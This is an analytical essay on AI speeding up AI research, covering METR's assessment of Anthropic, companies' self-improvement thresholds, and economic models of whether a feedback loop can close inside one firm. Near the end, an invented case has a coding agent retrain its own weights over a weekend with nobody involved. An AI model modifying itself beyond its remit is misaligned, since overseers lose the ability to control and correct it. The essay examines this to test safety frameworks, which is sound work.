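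AI may also have made the code longer. In an earlier METR trial, open-source developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. If Anthropic's new code is padded by a factor of 1.83, Kwa's rough central estimate, the 8-fold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold. In a version of the model where AI helps less with the most important code, researchers' output then rises about 2-fold. Kwa doubts that padding explains much more than that, because AI was already writing most of the code when output per person began its jump from 2.5 to 5.8 times its old level between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026.

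A company's pace depends on compute as well as on people. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, in which the speed-up of research is roughly

(speed-up of labour)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45.

If compute stays the same, researchers who get 2.83 times as much done speed up research by a factor of 1.77. They would need to get about 3.5 times as much done to double the pace of research. Tripling compute raises research effort by a factor of about 1.6 without any help from AI, but compute has been tripling about every year, so normal progress already included this gain. The exponents behind these figures are one researcher's estimate. Anthropic puts the increase in researchers' output needed to double its progress much higher, which implies that labour counts for far less.

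### Eleven weeks of company data

METR's assessment of Anthropic, which covered 12 August to 29 October, drew on more than code counts. According to Mowshowitz, the evidence included scores and compute figures for unreleased models, the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms over the years, headcount, spending on agents, and about 15 interviews with key staff.

METR is confident that training compute did not start to grow faster, so compute growth cannot explain why Anthropic's models began to improve at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Infobae reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with a great deal of uncertainty. If that estimate is right, AI use accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it the models would have been improving at about 1.2 times the earlier rate. METR also believes that other causes played a large role in late 2025, when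 the acceleration began.

The 80% figure is the best public estimate of AI's contribution, but it does not separate the model from the organisation. "Use of AI" covers a better model, ten times as many agents running on the same model, and staff who have learned to manage them. The finding about training compute does not settle this either, because the chips that run agents are a separate expense.

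The Indian Express reports that Anthropic staff estimated a 12-fold productivity gain from the company's strongest internal model, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The company was largely the same and the model was new, which suggests that the increase came from the model. But the estimates come from quick Slack polls, which METR considers very weak evidence, and the staff had also had a few more months of practice.

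METR estimates the speed-up at 1.9 but would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It also warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to the normal pace would look like acceleration. The technical report for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.7, and METR got a higher figure because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Because the estimate depends so much on the latest few models, it could fall again if the next one improves less than expected.

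### How the companies judged their own thresholds

Anthropic's verdicts and the evidence behind them changed over nine months. In February, Anthropic based its verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR reviewed Anthropic's case and did not think it adequately supported the conclusion that the risk was low. METR objected to the survey's small sample and to the coarseness and framing of its questions, and pointed to its own research on how poorly people judge their gains from AI. In the best-known example, open-source developers in a METR trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

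When METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* appeared in May, Anthropic already had a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, than those the review covers. Like Anthropic's report, the review applies only to Opus 4.6 and less capable models. Anthropic had assessed Mythos Preview separately in April. It found the acceleration "well short" of a sustained doubling due to AI, and said the gains were mostly in engineering, not research judgement. Kwa points out that Anthropic did not publish its method, so outsiders could not tell whether the method measured the same thing as staff members' estimates of their own productivity.

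The estimates then rose quickly. September's technical report for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, the one for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7, and METR estimated 1.9. METR also read the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and, according to KSL, concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' assessment and thought that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for acceleration, though this was not an official finding. Five days after METR published, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

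That verdict was a judgement about the company, because it rested on actual and expected progress. METR and Anthropic measure progress with the scores of successive models, so benchmarks contributed to the verdict, but no single score decided it. According to Sam McCandlish, whose statement ETV Bharat reproduces, METR had found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. A test for a model that could replace Anthropic's researchers would therefore presumably have come out negative, even while the records showed the company's progress doubling.

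OpenAI's September post does not say whether its models have reached its thresholds for self-improvement. The research intern is a goal that OpenAI set for itself, and its framework does not mention one. The post does contain evidence relevant to the High threshold, which requires help equal to a very capable mid-career engineer for every researcher. With 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, OpenAI's researchers already have more than one assistant each, measured in hours. But the frequency of human interventions suggests that on longer tasks the agents are often not as good as mid-career engineers. The framework gives no formula for weighing the hours against the quality, so OpenAI has to make that judgement itself.

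Google's framework lets the company use both kinds of evidence, but it gives no number for "substantially faster", so an outsider would find it hard to dispute the result.

### Who checks from outside

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay posted online, objects that OpenAI itself certifies where it stands. In the technical report for GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category for which OpenAI listed no outside evaluator. OpenAI used the company SecureBio and the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, for biology, and CAISI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the company Irregular for cybersecurity.

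The omission is easier to understand if self-improvement shows up mainly in company records. Someone testing a model's biology capabilities needs access to the model and a set of difficult questions. Someone testing whether OpenAI's researchers have sped up needs access to unreleased models, compute bills and staff, which OpenAI has more reason to keep private. An outside check is therefore harder to arrange, but also more necessary, because nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement later on the released model.

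The essay also argues that OpenAI cannot measure the fivefold pace in its Critical threshold. OpenAI has not defined a generation of models clearly enough for two people to agree on when one has arrived. Epoch AI's estimate of how quickly training algorithms improve has a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a threefold range, and this is one of the better-measured trends. A claimed fivefold speed-up could therefore be partly measurement error.

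As a remedy, the essay proposes stopping when a model can complete half of the tasks that take a person two months, as tested by an independent body. This threshold would be clearer and harder for a company to influence. But it would test one model instead of measuring the company, so it would not be triggered by a company that doubled its pace with thousands of less capable assistants. The test also does not exist yet. METR could establish only that Claude Mythos Preview manages tasks of at least 16 hours, which is about a twentieth of two months' full-time work.

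OpenAI's September post answers part of this criticism without mentioning it. OpenAI published its methods along with its results, promised to continue doing so, and said the law should require it and other companies to track their progress publicly. It took its categories of research work from Epoch AI. But OpenAI used its own classifier to judge whether the agents succeeded, and nobody outside the company has examined the data, so the results still lack an independent check.

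Anthropic has gone further by letting METR examine non-public evidence, though it limited what METR could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and that METR had the right to disclose this and to say whether its findings depended on what was missing. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Even with all the evidence available to them, researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of it. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, but AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them, and it depends on their goodwill to be invited back.

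METR's review also differs from the permanent arrangement that Anthropic announced in September. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, give them access comparable to what its internal risk teams have, and have them monitor measures such as the automation index. McCandlish says that METR's work began well before that commitment and is separate from it. An evaluator who stays for a year could watch what happens to the pace when the company changes one thing at a time, which METR could not do in eleven weeks.

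### The same model in two organisations

Separating the two explanations requires varying the model and the organisation independently. The table gives invented figures for how fast a company might progress in four situations, compared with its pace in 2024.

| | 2024 staff, tools and number of agents | 2026 staff, tools and number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 model | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 2026 model | 1.3 | 1.9 |

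In this example, the new model alone adds 0.3 to the pace and the new organisation alone adds 0.1, but together they add 0.9. More than half of the gain appears only when the company has both. The model's contribution therefore has no single value, because it adds 0.3 in the old organisation and 0.8 in the new one. The benefit of stealing the model's weights would also depend on the thief's organisation. A small criminal group might get little of it, while a rival laboratory that already runs thousands of agents might get nearly all of it.

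A company could fill in the right-hand column by giving some research teams its newest model and others the previous one, with the same tools and the same budget for running agents. It could then give teams with the same model different numbers of agents. Such trials have become difficult to run. Kwa reports that METR could no longer run one comparing work with and without AI, because developers were too unwilling to work without it. They might object less to using the previous model. The teams would also have to avoid sharing improvements, or those with the older model would benefit from the newer one.

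The trial would have to measure the whole company as well as the teams. When security rules restricted work on OpenAI's new Astra model in August, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, but the total barely changed because researchers moved so much work to other models. The restriction affected the models they were training, not the ones assisting them. But staff who lost their best AI assistant would probably also rearrange their work, and measuring only the teams would make that look like a fall in research.

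Comparing companies would be a stronger test of the explanations than comparing teams in one laboratory, which share managers, tools and habits. Sales of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models provide only a rough version of this test, because customers get the released models and have far less compute to run them on. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, loosely puts the difference at 10,000-fold. In a fair comparison, a smaller developer would use the same internal model for several months, with enough compute to run as many agents per researcher as Anthropic does. If its pace also doubled, most of the speed-up would come from the model. If its pace hardly changed, most of what made Anthropic faster would lie outside the model, and even a very thorough test of the model would miss it.

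## Can the feedback loop close inside one company?

If a developer's AI could do all of its research, the developer could test whether the feedback loop closes inside one company by no longer buying chips, hiring people or reading other companies' papers. If its models still improved faster and faster, the loop would have closed, and the company's records could show all of it. If progress slowed until new chips or ideas arrived from outside, the loop would run through the industry, and a threshold for one developer would cover only part of it.

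No developer has reached this point, so the evidence comes from models of economic growth and from data on how much progress research effort has produced so far.

### A company with a fixed supply of chips

The simplest model follows one quantity, software efficiency (A), which doubles when the same chips can do twice as much AI work. The researchers in this example are programs, so doubling A also doubles the number of researchers the company can run.

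Progress then speeds up or slows down depending on how much harder each improvement is than the last. Economists measure this with the returns to research, r, which is the number of times A doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Each doubling of A therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 1.78 times as much research, but the company has twice as many researchers, so it takes 1.78 / 2, or 0.89, times as long. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much research and 1.35 times as long.

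In symbols, the proportional growth rate of A is

(1/A) × dA/dt = c × A^(1 − 1/r),

where c is a constant that sets the initial pace. If r is above 1, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as A rises. If r is exactly 1, growth is steady, and if r is below 1, it slows down. This is the same contest between effort and difficulty as in Bostrom's formula, but r is something that researchers can try to estimate. The table starts from a first doubling that takes six months.

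| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8.1 months | 10.9 months | 27 years |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 4.8 months | 3.1 years |
| 1.9 | 4.3 months | 3.1 months | 1.7 years |

With r at 1.2, each doubling is enough shorter than the last that A would become infinite after 55 months. No real process doubles without limit, because chips can only work so fast and even a large number of researchers must solve some problems in order. At some point r must fall below 1, and nobody knows how much improvement is possible before then. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* therefore makes the distance to the limits of software one of the main inputs to its model.

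The simple model also leaves out tasks that only people can do, shortages of data, the wait for training runs, and limits on computing power for experiments.

### What past research suggests about r

In 2025, the research organisation Forethought argued that r is high enough. Its *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of human researchers has grown. They found that the software probably improved faster. They argued that if this continued after full automation, AI could create dramatically more advanced AI within months, even with a fixed amount of computing power.

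*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) reaches a similar but more cautious conclusion. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They judge that software alone could drive an intelligence explosion, and that AI has not yet reached the productivity gains needed to start one but is probably getting close.

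Their figures for r come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied three areas of AI research and got central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide, running from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last lies entirely above 1.

Chan and colleagues also calculated that, if the average of these estimates is right, each doubling of training efficiency would take about 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, they found that progress would be ten times as fast as it is today after about 17 months.

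That calculation depends on λ as well as r. Economists use λ for the net effect of extra researchers duplicating each other's work or helping each other. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of discovery at that moment. With λ included, the exponent in the growth equation becomes λ(1 − 1/r), so r determines whether progress accelerates and λ affects how sharply. The estimates behind the 17 months average 1.40 for λ, so doubling the researchers more than doubles the pace. That is hard to believe of millions of copies of one model working at once. With the same r, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months if λ is 1 and nearly four years if λ is 0.5.

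The true r could be lower or higher than these estimates. The data come from years in which developers were also using far more compute, so some of what looks like better software may have worked only because the models were getting bigger. For example, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, gives large gains at high compute and small ones at low compute. If so, r would be lower on a fixed supply of chips. But r could also be higher, because most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining and better tools around the model, and because a more capable AI researcher might contribute more than any number of mediocre ones.

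The estimates also describe whole fields rather than single companies. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each area. These researchers worked for many employers and read one another's results, so an r of 1.2 or 1.9 is the return for the whole community. A company that stopped learning from others might get a much lower return.

The more AI increases a company's research output, the less the company depends on the rest of its field. Suppose a company employs 5 of every 100 researchers in its field, and AI makes them three times as productive. The field's total effort rises from the equivalent of 100 researchers to 110, and the company still gets most of its useful ideas from elsewhere. If AI instead makes them a thousand times as productive, the company does the work of 5,000 researchers while everyone else does the work of 95, and losing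 access to outside research would hardly slow it down.

A multiple of that size is plausible for a company that can automate everything. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. In one set of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens for up to eight hours of work. At that rate, the chips could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, while frontier companies now employ thousands. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction. Their estimate assumes that an expert AI researcher would need no more computing power than today's models, and that the company would use all of its capacity for research, leaving none for customers.

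If these numbers are even roughly right, the unit to analyze shifts from the industry to the single company as AI research becomes more automated. The industry's shared research matters a great deal to each developer at today's level of automation, but at full automation one company's AI workforce could do more research than everyone else combined, provided it had enough compute to run its experiments.

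### More researchers on the same chips

Twenty million AI researchers would have to share the same computers to test their ideas. If an idea about training is not useful until it has been tried on a large model, most of them would be waiting for computer time, and adding more researchers would not improve software efficiency.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily AI developers can replace computing power with cognitive work. They looked at how OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between research compute and staff from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. A company should respond by shifting heavily towards compute if the two are interchangeable, but hardly at all if it needs both in fixed proportions.

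The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures the size of this response. In their first model, Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58. If researchers became twice as expensive relative to compute, a company would use about six times as much compute per researcher. When σ is above 1, more thought can make up for less compute, for example by improving the choice and design of experiments. The loop could then close on existing chips if r is high enough.

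Their second model counts the experiments that research compute can run at close to the size of the largest models, rather than the compute itself. Those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher's pay, even though chips became cheaper. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

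The same 27 observations therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether small experiments are good enough. The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu estimated research compute by multiplying every company's training compute by one third, the ratio a news outlet had reported for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI has since estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, a ratio of nine. The size of the ratio makes no difference to σ as long as it stayed the same for every company and year. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that if it changed, their second estimate of σ could be badly wrong.

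In a summary of their paper, Eth and Davidson reply to the compute objection by pointing out that better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so a company could run more and more of them on the same chips. Suppose a company can run 100 tests, each 1% of the size of its biggest training run, and then makes all training ten times as efficient. If the old tests remain informative, it can now run 1,000. But the biggest run on the same chips now produces a much stronger model. If a useful test must still be 1% of the size of that run, the company can still run only 100. Chan and colleagues make the same point, and call the evidence on compute mixed.

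A company could get around a shortage of compute by getting better at predicting the properties of large models from small ones. Researchers who can extrapolate reliably from a run one thousandth of full size need far less compute than if they had to use one hundredth. They already predict some properties this way, and further research, including research by AI, could improve the predictions. So whether one company can close the loop depends partly on how good AI is at experimental research.

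If the number of large experiments limits progress, the extra researchers in the earlier example would help much less. A company with 10% of the industry's chips could have millions of AI researchers and still run only about 10% of the industry's large experiments. It would still need results from elsewhere, so the industry would remain the right unit of analysis even after every company had automated its research.

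Compute matters for what the algorithms can deliver as well as for finding them. Cunningham's group, whose estimates come below, give an extreme example in which AI capability is

C = min(A, T) × T,

where T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles C from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A any further does nothing until the company gets more compute. Real algorithms are not this strict, but Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that recent progress in pretraining had been faster at large scale, about 2.5-fold a year, than at small scale, about 1.5-fold. If that pattern continues, a company with fixed chips would find that its best new ideas were meant for computers it did not have.

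Training also takes time. Chan and colleagues note that a large run can last three months or more. At ten times today's pace, three months would bring two and a half years' worth of progress, so a model would be long out of date by the time its training finished. Smaller updates or shorter runs would avoid some of this delay. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) analyzes theoretically how such delays between rounds of research affect an explosion, but there is no direct evidence of how much they would slow one down.

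Tasks that AI cannot do are a separate obstacle. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) sets compute shortages aside and splits the simple model's A into two kinds of progress. Greater efficiency lets a company run more AI researchers, while greater capability lets AI do tasks that only people could do before. In the paper's model, a 1% improvement in technology yields η% more research per unit of compute and reduces the share of human-only tasks by μ%. The tasks depend on one another, so doing far more of one does little to make up for doing too little of another.

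If people still do 10% of the work and μ is 0.5, doubling the level of technology cuts their share to about 7%. By Amdahl's law, AI's maximum speedup of the whole job then rises from 10 times to about 14 times. If μ were zero, the maximum would stay at 10 times however often the company doubled its efficiency. A company whose models become cheaper but no more capable would therefore stall, even with a high r.

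### How strong the loop is now

The models so far describe a company that has automated everything. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, the economists behind METR's models of recursive self-improvement, have also tried to estimate how strong the loop is at today's level of automation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) examines when acceleration in AI progress becomes self-sustaining, meaning that it would continue without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and training compute.

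Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × extra research effort per gain in capability × extra capability per gain in algorithms > 1.

The first is how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows faster. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have staff and compute, so Cunningham and colleagues set this value at 1. For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and find that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points. The condition then holds if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%.

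The 15% follows from a rough calculation. With a return of 1, a company whose algorithms have become three times as efficient needs about three times the research effort to keep improving them at the same rate. The better algorithms also add 7 points of capability. If each point adds 15% to research effort, 7 points nearly triple it, which is just about enough to maintain the rate of progress without new staff or chips. If each point adds only 9%, research effort rises by about 1.8 times, and progress slows unless the company adds staff or chips.

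Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, in recent years, each additional point in a model's score has raised engineers' productivity by about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them about four times as productive, which is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very probably too high. They conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it has been getting stronger.

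That conclusion is fragile. One estimate of algorithmic progress that the paper lists, by Ho, is 10-fold a year. If that figure is right and everything else stays the same, the return to research is about 2.1, and the required gain falls from 15% per point to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. On the other hand, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing 9-fold a year while algorithmic progress is still 3-fold, the return is 0.5 and the required gain rises to about 31%. The paper's data cannot rule out either case.

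The 18-month average may also hide a recent increase. If research effort doubled between Claude Mythos 5 and Anthropic's strongest internal model, as the staff polls might suggest, the loop would have passed the threshold as long as the new model scored no more than about four and a half points higher. But the polls are weak evidence, and research effort also depends on chips.

METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate does not settle the matter either, because Anthropic was adding compute throughout. To test whether a loop sustains itself, one has to see what happens when such inputs stop growing. A company can double its pace with AI's help and then settle at the new speed, or slow down once it stops adding chips. Anthropic's November announcement that it had met its acceleration threshold shows outsiders that progress has sped up, but not that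 the loop has closed.

A feedback loop can sustain itself briefly and then slow down, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each using half the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. If it makes that process 100 times as efficient, training as a whole becomes only about twice as efficient, because the other process still needs as much compute as before. Some improvements are also inherently limited. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. AI will probably progress fastest on problems where a computer can check the result quickly, so a company could see a dramatic speed-up for a few months and then have to wait for people to solve the remaining problems.

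The same unevenness affects what the loop produces. An AI that keeps getting better at optimising training code may not get better at law, management or laboratory work. Chan and colleagues note that an AI developer can test software changes quickly, while progress in fields like biology may depend on slower and more expensive feedback from the physical world. One company might therefore close the loop for AI research and still need feedback from hospitals, factories and customers to make its models much better at anything else.

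### Chips and money from outside

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) divides the ways AI can speed up AI development into three feedback loops. AI can improve the software that developers train and run, improve chip technology, and help produce more chips.

Only the software loop can run entirely inside an AI developer. A developer can use a better algorithm on its existing machines almost immediately, but better chips require chip designers, manufacturers and equipment suppliers. Google designs its own AI chips, so it can run part of the chip loop in-house, but it relies on other companies to make them. Producing more chips takes years because it requires factories, power and construction, and may eventually require robots.

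The software and hardware feedback loops can make up for each other's weaknesses. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Davidson and three economists in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could cause explosive growth, even though some tasks remain hard to automate. This could not happen inside one AI developer, because it also depends on chipmakers. Someone who watches only developers such as OpenAI or Anthropic, or only chip production, could miss an acceleration that depends on the other.

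Money connects AI developers to the rest of the economy. A better model earns more revenue, which pays for chips to train a still better one. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop can be strong enough to accelerate progress even if algorithms don't improve. They apply the same equations to the whole economy or to one company, and say the effect is already visible in companies. Outside investment funds much of developers' spending, so the loop also depends on what investors expect.

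A single company that suddenly earns more can buy more chips at roughly the current price, even if global production stays flat, because it can buy chips that would otherwise have gone to its rivals. If every developer earns more at once, they bid up the price, and the industry speeds up only when factories produce more chips. A company's feedback loop through money can therefore close in months by leaving competitors with fewer chips, while the industry's loop takes as long as expanding production. A record of one developer's rapid progress would exaggerate how fast AI as a whole was moving.

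People outside the industry can also interrupt this loop by opposing the construction of data centres. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A company whose loop runs only through software avoids this obstacle because it does not need planning permission.

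### What competitors learn from the leader

If one company does close the loop, how long it remains the only one depends on how its advances spread to competitors. Competitors can learn from its papers, products and former staff. They can also train their own models on its models' answers, which lets them copy an ability without discovering how the company produced it.

The best indicator of how fast this happens is the gap between the leading models and the best open ones, whose weights anyone can download. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 analysis by J. Edwards and Luke Emberson, who put the lag at four months. At today's pace, a four-month lead is too short for most of the consequences Yudkowsky feared. It also suggests that the methods behind a new model do not stay exclusive for long, which supports treating the whole industry as the unit of analysis.

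But the gap in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. If progress at the leading company became ten times as fast, a competitor four months behind would lack progress that would take 40 months at today's pace. If r is above 1, progress accelerates, so the gap grows even when both companies follow the same path four months apart. If r is below 1, progress slows, and the same lag would matter less each year.

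The four-month figure also covers only released models. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, 2026) reports interviews with 25 AI researchers, 17 of whom expected companies or governments to increasingly keep models with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. Competitors cannot train on the answers of such a model or examine it for clues, though they could still hire the people who built it. If the researchers' forecast comes true, the figure will become a worse guide to a company's lead when that lead matters most.

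It is also unclear how much of the lag reflects learning from the leader. A follower might reach the same point four months later because it copied the leader, or because everyone was working on the same obvious next step with similar chips. Either way, stopping one company would delay the rest only a little, if at all. But if the leader sped up, competitors who depend on copying would speed up with it as long as they could see its models, while those working independently would fall behind until they had automated their own research. Now that METR has measured one developer's acceleration, researchers could check whether the others have stayed the same number of months behind, which would mean that they had accelerated too.

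### Testing whether the loop can close

Much of the disagreement exists because developers do not publish numbers they already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask for each company's spending on staff, experiments and running AI for research. With several years of these figures, economists could estimate r for a company instead of a field. They could also stop guessing how much compute goes to research, which weakens Whitfill and Wu's results.

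Another suggested way to estimate how well researchers can substitute for compute is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If they expect 40% more progress from doubling either one alone, researchers can still substitute for much of the compute. If they expect 5% from doubling either one alone and 100% from doubling both, the company needs researchers and compute in close to fixed proportions. The managers' estimates may be inaccurate, because most have never had twice the staff with the same amount of compute.

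An experiment would be more convincing. A trial that gives teams different numbers of agents could also vary their experimental compute. Varying the number of agents costs less than varying the number of staff and allows much larger differences, such as 100 times as many agents on the same chips. A difference that large is closer to the situation in the models than a doubling is, though still far from 20 million researchers. If the teams with more agents kept making faster progress, compute would be a weaker barrier than the pessimistic version of Whitfill and Wu's analysis suggests. The teams would have to work on improvements that matter for the largest models, since small, easily checked optimisations could give a falsely encouraging result.

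None of this would show whether a company still depends on others for ideas. To find out, a developer could record whether each improvement to its training process came from its own AI, its own staff, a published paper, a new employee or a competitor's product. If the share from outside stayed high while AI took over the work, the company would be automating its part of an industry-wide loop. If that share fell towards zero and progress continued to speed up, the loop would be closing inside the company, at least for ideas.

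## Four cases tested against the framework texts

A company has to strengthen its safeguards only when it crosses a threshold, even if it knows exactly where its progress comes from. The thresholds for AI research are short enough to test on examples. The four cases below are invented, including their numbers. In each, the company has adopted the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google frameworks and replaced OpenAI's and Google's names with its own. A pace of 1 means normal progress without significant help from AI. OpenAI has been rewriting its framework, so the results for OpenAI apply only to the 2025 text.

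No model in these cases can do the whole job of even one research team, so none meets Anthropic's test of replacing "our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" or Google's automation threshold, and none is the "superhuman research-scientist agent" that OpenAI counts as Critical. The other thresholds depend on how much AI helps or how fast progress is.

### One agent retrains itself over a weekend

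A company leaves a coding agent running over a weekend with access to its own scaffold and a training cluster. The agent rewrites its tools, prepares training data and retrains its own weights. By Monday, the share of the company's hardest programming problems it can solve has risen from 40% to 80%, but it is no better at anything else. Over the following months, the company's models improve at the usual pace because its researchers already had enough code and were short of chips.

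OpenAI's wording comes closest to covering this case. A model is at the Critical level if it is "capable of recursively self improving", and the agent has just improved itself. But the only part of OpenAI's definition of that phrase that could still apply here is producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". A weekend is fast enough, but the agent improved only one skill on one weekend, so it is clearly not Critical. If it did this every weekend and each gain were broad enough to count as a generation, OpenAI's condition might first apply after three months, when the company would have about thirteen new generations.

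It is unclear whether the agent meets OpenAI's High level, because the phrase "The model's impact" could mean what the agent has done for the researchers so far or what it could do if each of them had a copy. It has done little so far, but if each researcher had a copy, each might well have the equivalent of a mid-career engineer.

This case clearly does not meet Anthropic's threshold, because the threshold concerns progress in "AI aggregate capabilities". If the company averaged ten skills with equal weight, a 40-point gain in one would raise the average by 4 points. The words "observe or expect" leave some room for judgement, so a company with good reason to expect similar gains in the other nine skills over the next few weekends could cross the threshold before those gains happened. The case clearly does not meet Google's acceleration threshold either, because that requires "AI progress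 substantially accelerating from historical rates".

The companies would probably still examine the agent. OpenAI's framework covers important agents that it uses only internally, if they substantially advance what AI can do. Google may check whether a round of further training has materially changed the agent's capabilities. Such tests might show that the agent had crossed a threshold for cyberattacks, because programming skill helps with hacking. Anthropic has to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has already analysed. All of these rules depend on what the agent can or might do, so retraining itself with nobody involved would not trigger any of them.

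Human oversight does matter to Anthropic. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company told investors it did not currently expect to be able to use Claude safely to design and build new frontier models without meaningful human oversight. Anthropic is considering a change to its framework to preserve human control. The present threshold for automated research has no condition about oversight, so a company could remove human oversight of one agent's training without getting closer to the threshold.

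### Thousands of agents speed up one company

Another company runs 5,000 agents that write code, launch experiments and sort results. None of them can change its own code or weights. Together they have raised the company's pace to 2.2, and it is still rising each quarter. The agents run on three models, each handling about a third of the work.

The company clearly meets Anthropic's threshold. Its pace is more than double, automation is the cause, and the trend points to further acceleration. If a normal year brings a 9-fold gain in effective compute, as in Anthropic's example, a pace of 2.2 brings a gain of

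9^2.2 ≈ 126,

compared with the 81 that marks a doubling. If compute itself still grows 3-fold, algorithms have to supply the other 42-fold, which is 3.4 normal years of algorithmic progress in one.

The result would be less clear if the pace had levelled off at 2.2 times the earlier rate, because Anthropic's threshold also requires that continuing the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. At that pace, a company could make eleven years of progress in five and still argue that it had never crossed the threshold.

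Google's acceleration threshold is clearly met as well. People have used the models to accelerate AI development, and 2.2 times the historical rate is substantial in the ordinary sense. Google plans to use evidence about its own progress to decide whether it has reached the threshold, which suggests that one company's progress can count as "AI progress".

OpenAI's Critical level is clearly not met. A generation that took 20 weeks in 2024 now takes about nine, and OpenAI's example requires four. At 2.2 times the 2024 pace, the company could make 4.4 years of progress in two years without its models becoming Critical. Even a company that reached the fivefold pace would get a late warning. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* estimates that such a company would make about three years of effective progress before the condition applied.

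The High level is undecided because OpenAI's wording ties the effect to a single model. The 5,000 agents surely help more than one good engineer per researcher would, so High would clearly be met if one model ran them all. But the company uses three models, and if it withdrew any one of them, the other two could take over most of the work. Each model's own impact therefore looks small, even though their combined impact is large.

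Anthropic faced a similar question in November. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the 9th, it said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day the company announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a model and the second is about the direction of the company's research. A company that assessed only individual models would have reported only the first.

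Real speed-up estimates are also uncertain. According to Zinner, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the private version of Anthropic's August risk report, but most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the July models had not crossed the threshold. If the invented company's 2.2 were as uncertain as METR's later estimate of 1.9, the true figure could be anything from about 1.7 to 3.2, so the company's managers could not be sure they had passed 2.

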